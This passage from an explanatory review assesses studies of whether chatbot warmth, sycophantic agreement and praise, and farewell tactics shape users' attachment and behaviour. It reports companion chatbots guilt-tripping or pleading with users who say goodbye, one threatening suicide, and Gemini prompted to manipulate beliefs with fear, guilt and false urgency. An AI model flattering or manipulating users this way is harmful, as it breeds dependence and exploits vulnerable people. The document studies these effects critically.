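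After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots dropped by 0.17 points per session, a small decline of about 3 points out of 100 in all, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session. More than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbots. People still found the warm ones more engaging on the last day.

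The decline matters more for training, because a company that collects ratings after single conversations would see something like the 11-point advantage and might train its chatbot to be warmer than people would prefer a month later.

The helpfulness ratings may be the most useful result for studying reinforcement. Users rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, so perceived usefulness is unlikely to explain the other differences between them. Memory of earlier conversations also had little effect on any of the main outcomes, even though 84 per cent of people whose chatbot had it noticed it, so a chatbot's growing knowledge of its user is less likely to explain much of what happened, at least within four weeks.

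### Sadness in the last week

Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose faster with warmer chatbots, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of dose. Kirk and colleagues describe this as deepening attachment, but they also report that the rise came mainly from the final week.

In the statement people were rating, "finished this week" referred to a weekend's break on the first three Fridays, but on the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good. Participants were also losing a daily routine and a source of pay, which may be why sadness rose in the cold groups too. Random assignment gives good evidence that people were sorrier to part with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. The evidence that their wanting had grown over the month is much weaker, because a person could be just as attached in week two and have no reason to feel sad until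 week four.

People's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. The researchers contrast this with friendships, in which excitement fades but understanding usually grows.

True attachment would also bring grief and a longing to restore the relationship after a lasting loss, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The trial took its last measurements on the day people lost access to the chatbot, so it could not show whether anyone missed it a week later.

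The other sign of wanting was how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the future. At the end, people who had used a warm chatbot rated this likelihood 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised it by 7.4 points. Among people who had only one session, neither the chatbot's warmth nor the topic made a significant difference a month later.

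*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports a similar result from a different month-long study. Routine conversation with a general-purpose OpenAI chatbot moved people's preferences for emotional support towards AI, although nobody had prompted them to use it for that. Both results concern what people say they would do. After a month with a friendly chatbot, people may have learned only that such conversations are less odd than they expected, and may never start one themselves.

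### The most effective dose

Most of the effects of warmth peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, the warmest setting. This was true of how engaging people found the chatbot, how sad they were to stop and how likely they thought they were to seek AI companionship. Averaging the two warm doses therefore understates the effect of the 0.5 dose.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version put people off the way nearly human robots do, perhaps because people find it hard to believe a chatbot that claims to have lived a life. Their preliminary study makes it unlikely that garbled replies were the cause. The peak's exact position is uncertain because the trial tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

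The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. Relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.27, which they note is close to the dose with the greatest effect. But the trial can't show how much difference moving a commercial chatbot from 0.27 to 0.5 would make, and the scores came from another language model judging single replies.

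### Choosing to say goodbye

Questionnaire answers can reflect what people think they ought to feel, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. After finishing every task, participants read that the servers would shut down. They could either say goodbye to their chatbot or end the study immediately. Pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned them nothing more. Some companion apps discourage users from leaving, but participants in this test had to choose to stay.

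About 44 per cent of participants said goodbye. Their average sadness rating was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so, so the choice seems to reflect some of what the questionnaire measured. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots.

But the warm and cold groups as a whole did not differ significantly (p = 0.389), because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues think these people were curious about how such a formal chatbot would handle a farewell. As evidence, they note that 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative about it afterwards, against 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the measure, because some of the goodbyes to the warmer chatbots probably came from curiosity as well.

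In the single-session study, 28 per cent of people said goodbye. After a month, the rate was about 1.6 times as high. The researchers write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye, but it was the odds that doubled. The two groups also came from separate studies, without random assignment between them. People in the single-session study made their choice after 30 to 40 minutes with a program they had just started using, when it is easy to leave without saying goodbye. A month of daily conversation might make a goodbye feel polite even to someone who doesn't care about having another conversation.

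### One extra case in twenty

Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Wanting fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The paper describes the 23.4 per cent of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. But such a group would exist even if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell for 42.5 per cent, so if the trends were independent, about 29 per cent (0.682 × 0.425) would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

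Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 20 people who had a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one additional person fell into the group. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that about 26 per cent of people with a warm chatbot fell into the group, compared with about 21 per cent of people with a cold one. The equivalent number was 28 for emotional conversations compared with policy debates, and 12 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with policy debates with a cold one.

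The p-values for these estimates, 0.012 for warmth and 0.037 for emotional topics, come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, which would put the p-value for emotional topics above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

Even with a smaller p-value, the warm groups could have had more cases without any extra wanting. People using the cold chatbots came to find them more engaging over the month, so fewer of them could meet the condition that liking fell. A further analysis subtracted each person's trend in liking from their trend in wanting. It found larger differences (0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations) but has the same weakness.

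"Harm" is also a strong word for a pattern in two sets of ratings. A person would count as harmed if her sadness rose from 20 to 30 on the day the study ended and her rating of the chatbot fell from 75 to 72.

### Mood and health

The trial tested for harm using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and well-being. Warm and cold chatbots had nearly identical effects. The difference in emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06), and the difference in social health was similarly close to zero. These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm from four weeks of warmth unlikely. Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 3 points more than cold ones, but this advantage also faded.

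People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.09 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session participants, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not got worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. This interpretation depends on comparing two studies, and participants weren't randomised between them. The topics also differed in more than emotion. The chatbot had instructions to argue for each policy, and a daily argument may be good for people in ways that have little to do with avoiding their problems.

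The abstract's statement that a month of use conferred no discernible benefit also needs care, because the randomised comparison showed only no benefit from a warm chatbot over a cold one. To measure how chatbots in general affect people's health, the trial would have needed a randomly assigned group that didn't use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a later three-week trial that included such a group.

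### Who responded most

In the year before the trial, a third of the main participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4 per cent did so daily. Heavy AI users were 11.4 points sadder at the end of the week than people who rarely or never used AI, and rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 19.9 points higher. People with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging but were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards.

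Kirk and colleagues' tests give little support to their claim that these groups are more susceptible to AI's influence. If heavy users were more susceptible to companion-like chatbots, the gap between people who discussed their feelings with a warm chatbot and everyone else should have been larger among heavy users. The researchers ran 104 tests of this kind, covering many characteristics and outcomes, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Such tests need large samples, so moderate differences in susceptibility could still exist. Heavy users gave higher ratings whichever chatbot they had, perhaps because they already liked talking to AI.

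### Whether wanting reinforced itself

The trial recorded whether people thought they would seek AI companionship, but did not track whether they did. Some descriptions of the trial go further. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) says that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen also says that relationships with AI lead to "self reinforcement loops" of attachment and separation distress, while Kirk and colleagues write more cautiously that repeated exposure "may create self-reinforcing cycles of demand".

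The researchers' evidence for a cycle is that people who were sadder to lose the chatbot also thought they were more likely to seek AI companionship, especially if they had used a warm chatbot. Both answers came from the same people at about the same time. Someone who writes to a companion every night would probably give high ratings on both, whether or not one had led to the other. In a cycle, the desire for company would also lead people to use the chatbot more, and the extra use would increase the desire. The researchers fixed the amount of use in advance, so this could not happen in the trial.

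The trial also did not reward any particular action. Kirk and colleagues applied the steering vector to every reply at the same strength, whatever the participant had written. Participants returned each day partly because they were paid, and nearly 79 per cent completed every session, so there was little room for warmth to increase attendance. The researchers acknowledge that paid participants may not behave like ordinary users.

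The trial comes closest to answering the second of the four questions about reinforcement, since it shows that warmth changed people's feelings and intentions when the replies seemed equally helpful. It doesn't show a change in a behaviour that warmth had rewarded. It also leaves open whether any such behaviour would have depended on the warmth, lasted without it, or bothered people on reflection.

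Each week, participants in the trial discussed with the chatbot whether they were willing to continue in the study. Their answers could help, but the paper doesn't analyse them. The researchers could also have left the chatbots running for a month after the payments stopped and counted how many participants came back. No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2026.

Steering would make it fairly easy to test contingency properly, because researchers can change the dose from one reply to the next. They could give one group a chatbot that became warm only after a person confided something, and another a chatbot that became warm equally often but at random. If the first group began to confide more than the second, the warmth would have reinforced confiding. They could then set the dose to zero for everyone and see how long the difference lasted.

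## Agreement and praise as rewards

Unlike the constant warmth in the British trial, agreement and praise can follow one message and not the next, so they could teach people to write one thing rather than another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model can praise a user while disagreeing, or agree without praising.

If agreement and praise are reinforcers, they should bring users back or change what users write. Most experiments have studied whether users return, usually by asking people if they would.

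### Wanting to use an agreeable chatbot again

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being someone who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and been judged in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

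In both experiments, people who got the agreeable replies rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. They also rated the replies 9 per cent higher for quality, although the live chats had left them surer that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

Neither comparison model was neutral. Someone who has been told for eight rounds that she behaved unacceptably may not want to come back, so the 13 per cent could be due to disapproval acting as a punishment as much as to agreement acting as a reward.

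The version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with 801 people. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person made no significant difference to how agreement affected their judgement or willingness to make amends. The researchers conclude that sycophancy "drives engagement", which goes beyond their evidence. Participants stated an intention to return after one reply or conversation, but nobody checked whether they did.

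### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, published in May 2026, describes five studies with 3,075 people. Their comparison is fairer because the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second model removed any affirming language that remained in its replies. In the table, d is the difference between groups in standard deviations.

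| People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Rated the support they would want from AI or from someone close | They wanted more emotional support and recognition from people |
| 391 | Discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave more emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73) |
| 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing it with someone close | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to feel understood (d = 0.18) |
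| 1,364 | Spent three weeks with an assigned chatbot or none | The sycophantic chatbot came closer to friends and family as a preferred source of advice |
| 500 | Tried three chatbots and chose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

In the second study, people rated the two chatbots about equally for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Agreement therefore seems to have added something people valued without making the replies more informative.

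The three-week study randomly assigned American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations, each at least seven turns long. They discussed situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group without a chatbot only answered surveys at the start and end.

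Each week, people in the chatbot groups rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). According to the paper's abstract, people became "nearly as likely" to seek advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from those close to them. That comparison is based on the ratings, as the researchers did not record whom participants went to the next time they had a problem.

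The difference appeared early and persisted. If each conversation had strengthened a habit, the difference should have grown, although people could have learned what to expect within the first few days. About 84 per cent of people in the chatbot groups completed every session, and drop-out did not differ significantly between groups. Attendance doesn't help settle the question, though, because people earned a bonus for finishing.

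People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, especially if it was sycophantic. This conflicts with the British trial, in which that feeling faded, and faded faster with warmer chatbots. But the British measure also covered feeling connected, and half of those participants discussed policy, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But they spent about as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. The researchers suggest that people's friends seemed worse in comparison with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13.

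Alternatively, the chatbot may have turned users against their friends by taking the users' side in disputes. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, though three weeks of such conversations might.

The last of the five studies comes closer to measuring a choice. People had three-turn conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. If they had chosen at random, a third would have picked the sycophantic one. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The study measured this preference after only three turns, and the British trial suggests such preferences can weaken with repetition.

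### When the choice has consequences

An experiment with real consequences found the opposite preference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. For each decision, participants got no chatbot, an ordinary one or one told to be more sycophantic. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted it again for a later decision, knowing that their answer could count.

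Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10).

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it, and the instructions increased this difference to 59 points. So Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want more agreement than chatbots already give, while Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. Both results make sense if people like agreement up to a point, much as people in the British trial responded most to a moderately warm chatbot. The subject may also matter, since someone dividing up an investment has more use for a counterargument than someone who wants comfort after a quarrel.

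None of these experiments observed people returning to a chatbot of their own accord. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update reportedly increased return visits, but it changed much more than how flattering the model was.

### Does praise depend on what the user does?

To find out whether a chatbot's praise depends on a particular user behaviour, researchers have to label what the user does in each message and whether the next reply praises them. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, prepared for a 2027 conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues did this for a GPT-4o chatbot that helped young adults reflect on their careers over four days.

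The audit covered 17,930 messages and replies from two studies. Two people coded the same samples, and language models whose labels agreed well with theirs then coded the rest. In the main study, the chatbot was instructed not to be "overly agreeable", but it praised people in 51.7 per cent of its replies. That figure includes brief openers such as "Great", which made up about 40 per cent of the cases of praise in the hand-coded sample. More substantial praise therefore appeared in roughly a third of replies.

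When participants committed themselves to something, such as a career goal or a next step, praise followed 67 per cent of the time. After other kinds of message, such as exploring options or describing a setback, it followed between 48 and 57 per cent of the time. The contingency for making a commitment therefore lies between

ΔP = 0.67 − 0.57 = 0.10

and

ΔP = 0.67 − 0.48 = 0.19

with the exact value depending on the mix of other messages. Someone who replaced ten of those messages with commitments could expect only one or two more replies containing praise. Participants sent about 53 messages each on average, so they had little chance to notice the difference. In the key-pressing game described earlier, by comparison, ΔP during training was 0.6.

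Even this small contingency doesn't show that praise increased commitment. The programme moved from choosing a goal to planning concrete steps, so participants would have made more commitments later even without praise. The chatbot also praised participants in 45 per cent of the replies in which it asked them to decide. Praise therefore often came before a commitment as well as after it, and may have encouraged them to choose.

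ΔP for sending any message is about 0.5, because praise followed about half of all messages and never followed silence. The praise was therefore better suited to rewarding use of the app than to rewarding any particular kind of message. The earlier description of chatbots as steady fits this chatbot's replies, since it always answered, but not its praise, which was hard for users to predict.

Praise may also lose its value when a chatbot praises everything. Some of the users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once the chatbot seemed likely to validate any position, while others liked the support.

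Nepal and colleagues found no sign that praise affected how participants fared. The chatbot praised some people in 24 per cent of its replies and others in 73 per cent, but this difference predicted neither their well-being that evening nor how engaging or enjoyable they found the programme. People who received more praise had more doubts about their careers, but they had also started with more doubts, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. The chatbot seems to have responded to doubt with praise, much as a companion chatbot might respond to loneliness with sympathy.

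These results are some evidence against a strong effect of praise, but the person-level analysis included only 107 people, and everyone received at least some praise. The programme also lasted only four days and set the schedule, so the results can't show whether praise would have brought people back voluntarily.

Researchers could use the transcripts to test more directly whether praise reinforces commitment, by comparing what people did after the chatbot praised a commitment with what they did after a similar one it didn't praise. But the chatbot may praise the most confident commitments, which people would probably follow with further commitments even without praise.

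### Praise that users haven't earned

Vennemeyer and colleagues measure whether praise is excessive, which is a different question from whether it depends on behaviour. Their measure scores the praise in each reply and subtracts the amount that the user's contribution deserves:

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise

If the result is negative, the excess counts as zero. Warranted praise rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it.

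The researchers tested four models on synthetic users whose ability and answers they controlled. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the least deserving tenth of cases to 8.12 in the most deserving tenth, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The upper end of the warranted scale is probably imprecise, because once warranted praise exceeds observed praise, excess praise is zero however large the gap. Still, the model's praise clearly increased only weakly with merit.

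Excessive praise was rare in economics and chemistry questions and common in moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 gave it in 53.9 per cent of replies. Moral questions have no answer key, which may make it easier for a model to call an ordinary answer insightful. People who talk to a chatbot about their relationships probably receive excessive praise more often than people who ask it about chemistry.

Praise can shape behaviour even when a chatbot scores low for excess praise. A chatbot that praised only good arguments would score low on this measure and would also have a high ΔP for making good arguments. Teachers try to praise in this way, and deserved praise may be the most effective kind for training someone.

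One part of the experiment measures a contingency directly, by comparing replies to the same statement with and without the question "What do you think?" at the end. Adding the question raised the rate of excessive praise from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent for Qwen3 30B (a ΔP of about 0.17) and from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ΔP of about 0.04). Nothing else changed, so the question caused the increase. A user could learn to add the question to get more praise, but no real users took part, so the experiment can't show whether anyone does.

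### Inferring a chatbot's rewards from its replies

Audits can also examine whole conversations. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 messages and replies from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a set of rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Here the agent is the chatbot, so the rewards describe its preferences among replies mathematically and don't measure what the user finds rewarding.

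The method has four steps.

1. A language model sorts each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within, or a request for help. It sorts each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question, emotional validation or agreement with a belief.

2. The researchers calculate how often each kind of user message follows each combination of message and reply. This shows, for example, how often people remain distressed after getting advice.

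3. An algorithm searches for a reward for every combination of message and reply. It adjusts these rewards until an agent that mostly pursued them, taking later turns into account, would reply much as the chatbot did.

4. The rewards give each possible reply a long-run value, Q, which determines how likely the chatbot is to choose it:

P(reply | message) ∝ exp(Q)

If a follow-up question has a value of 2 and advice has a value of 1, the question is about 2.7 times (e²/e¹) as likely as the advice.

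The resulting probabilities are called a response policy. When users described internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than Replika or Character.AI, while Replika favoured follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its users talk to many different characters.

Only the GPT-4.1 data covered the same people over time, with 110 participants chatting weekly for four weeks. The estimated probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described distress from within, and by 6.5 points when the distress had an outside cause. In a simpler count of replies, only the decline for distress with an outside cause was statistically significant. The mix of user messages hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the trend, although people may have disclosed more within each category.

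Chu and colleagues conclude that "corrective friction" (follow-up questions and substantive pushback) declines as interaction continues. Their data support this for questions but not for pushback. The category that combined pushback with setting boundaries and referring people to outside help grew from 0.97 to 2.50 per cent of replies. Pushback itself rose, though it made up only 8 per cent of the increase. The labelling model also missed about two-thirds of the replies that human coders put in this category, so any trend in pushback is uncertain.

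The estimated probabilities of validation and of agreement with beliefs showed no significant trend. The decline in questions doesn't by itself show that agreement increased, because a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may have less to ask by week four.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred rewards may not resemble the ones used to train the chatbot. Different rewards can produce identical behaviour. If every reward in the example were 10 points higher, the follow-up question would still be 2.7 times as likely as advice. The chatbot's instructions and safety filters also affect the replies users see, and the seven categories leave out qualities, such as accuracy, that developers may have rewarded.

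Meta's chatbot said stray goodbyes, so an auditor who had only the transcripts might infer a large reward for saying goodbye. But Meta had rewarded only replies that seemed likely to earn hearts. The inferred reward would correctly describe the chatbot's behaviour, but not what its developers had tried to increase.

In this case, the method's predictions for new conversations were only about as accurate as those from simple counting (smoothed frequencies of each reply), though it did better for rare kinds of message. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply predicted better than either.

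The response policy is more useful than the inferred rewards for studying reinforcement, because it contains both of the probabilities that ΔP compares. For example, an auditor could subtract the probability of validation after ordinary messages from its probability after distress, to see whether expressing distress brings more validation. To learn whether the validation makes people express distress more often, researchers would have to treat the user, rather than the chatbot, as the agent, as Das and Lavoie did with votes and replies on Reddit. Changes in users' needs could still mislead them, as in any analysis of usage logs.

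## Farewell messages and manipulation tests

A goodbye may be a sign of attachment, as in the British trial, but it also signals to a chatbot that its user is about to leave. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School points out that an app earning money from engagement has an incentive to use that signal to delay the user.

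*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the long conversations on some services. Longer conversations have more chances to contain a word such as "bye", which may explain part of that difference.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average without Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

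Of the 374 manipulative replies, 34 per cent suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 21 per cent implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Twenty per cent pressed the user for an answer, 16 per cent hinted at something the user would miss, and 13 per cent described holding the user back, as in role-play. Only 3 per cent ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

These categories are broad, since a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive by design. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai had earlier used a reward model that favoured replies likely to keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps. Its methods may have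 changed since, but the result doesn't support the idea that optimising for longer conversations always produces clingy replies.

### Staying after saying goodbye

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 people each talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The program then told them to say goodbye by choosing one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

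In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from that experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
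| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The paper's claim of an increase of up to 14 times refers to messages sent after the hint. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the hint and 0.23 after the friendly goodbye, and the difference of 3.37 is more than 14 times 0.23. The multiple is large partly because people sent so few messages after the friendly goodbye. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

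The experiment doesn't isolate emotional pressure, because a friendly goodbye closes a conversation while the other replies leave something to respond to. Someone who reads "before you go, I want to say one more thing" has to send a message to find out what it is. A neutral question, such as what the user was having for dinner, would be a fairer comparison. The program also told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave themselves.

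After deciding whether to stay, people rated how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not for the extra time. That pattern fits short retorts better than renewed interest. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Because the ratings came after the decision, some who stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious.

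The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied after the manipulative message. About 75 per cent of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely. Politeness may therefore have kept many people talking, but the questionnaire didn't measure it.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it evidently doesn't require much of a relationship.

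### What repeated farewells would have to show

Staying longer once isn't evidence of reinforcement. Participants had never before stayed after saying goodbye to Jessie, so when it hinted at one more thing, no earlier reward for staying could have influenced them. They were responding to a prompt, much as people turn round when someone calls their name. De Freitas and colleagues also distinguish these tactics from "reward loops".

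Repeating the prompt could train the user, though not necessarily in the way a company would want. Suppose the woman who writes to her companion every night finds that it now pleads with her whenever she says goodbye. If she enjoys being missed, the plea could reinforce saying goodbye, and she might say it more often. If she dislikes the plea, she might learn to close the app without saying goodbye. If the pleading stops once she agrees to stay, the relief could reinforce staying, which would be negative reinforcement. A hint could also train her to stay if something interesting usually followed, but it would probably lose its effect if nothing did.

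A user would show learning if she stayed longer on the tenth night than on the first because of what had followed her earlier stays, or if she kept lingering for a while after the chatbot stopped pleading. Staying longer whenever it pleaded would not be enough to show learning.

She would also have to keep using the app. People's ratings suggest that pleas and restraint could drive users away, so an analysis of only those who stayed would overstate how well the tactics worked. The hint seems more likely to keep working when repeated, because it kept people longest without increasing their intention to quit. But a newer summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people engage less out of curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate. If so, the hint may stop working once users recognise it as manipulative.

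### Romantic relationships with chatbots

Interviews give some idea of what happens over longer periods. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, including companion apps, ChatGPT and Claude. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary exercise. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a companion paper, explains that participants had a week to look back over the relationship and pick out important moments, so the diary was not a day-to-day record.

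One woman said her Replika's response to her farewell made her doubt her decision to delete the app. A man who wanted to leave another app, Kindroid, went back because its characters' moving faces made them seem alive. A third participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. She ended the relationship and said she was scared to try another. Another user had based that companion on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role more than from any attempt by the company to retain the participant.

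The accounts closest to reinforcement concern validation. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She said she then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another turned to her companion more because she could count on it to take her side, whereas slot machines attract people with unpredictable rewards. Both women described a behaviour, a consequence and an increase in the behaviour. But their recollections can't establish how often the companions agreed with them, or whether the women just had more problems to discuss.

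One participant's companion blocked her when they quarrelled. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the design of these chatbots serves to keep users. Their evidence shows how some chatbots behaved, but users can't know why they behaved that way. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants had posted publicly about their relationships with chatbots and may not be typical users.

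### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Besides using farewell tactics to prolong a conversation, a chatbot can try to change what people believe or how they use their money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

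The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups discussed a topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told it to promote one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups and not to deceive the other. The third group read cards arguing for one side.

Participants then made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, donate or invest a bonus, or give up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't learn this until the end. The table gives the share of people who made each choice. The rows on changing sides include only people who had initially leaned against the side being promoted.

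| Choice | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Changed their preferred investment fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Invested some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Gave up some of the bonus for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

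Both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance. On health, only the version told to manipulate did. Effects on behaviour were smaller, and neither donations nor supplement trials differed significantly between groups. The investment result is ambiguous because people put their bonus into whatever mix of funds they had just chosen, so investing may show confidence in that choice more than obedience to Gemini.

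The researchers separately measured how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another language model labelled the replies, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's opinions or behaviour on policy.

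People changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which cues work, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But they add to the evidence that the two measures agree poorly.

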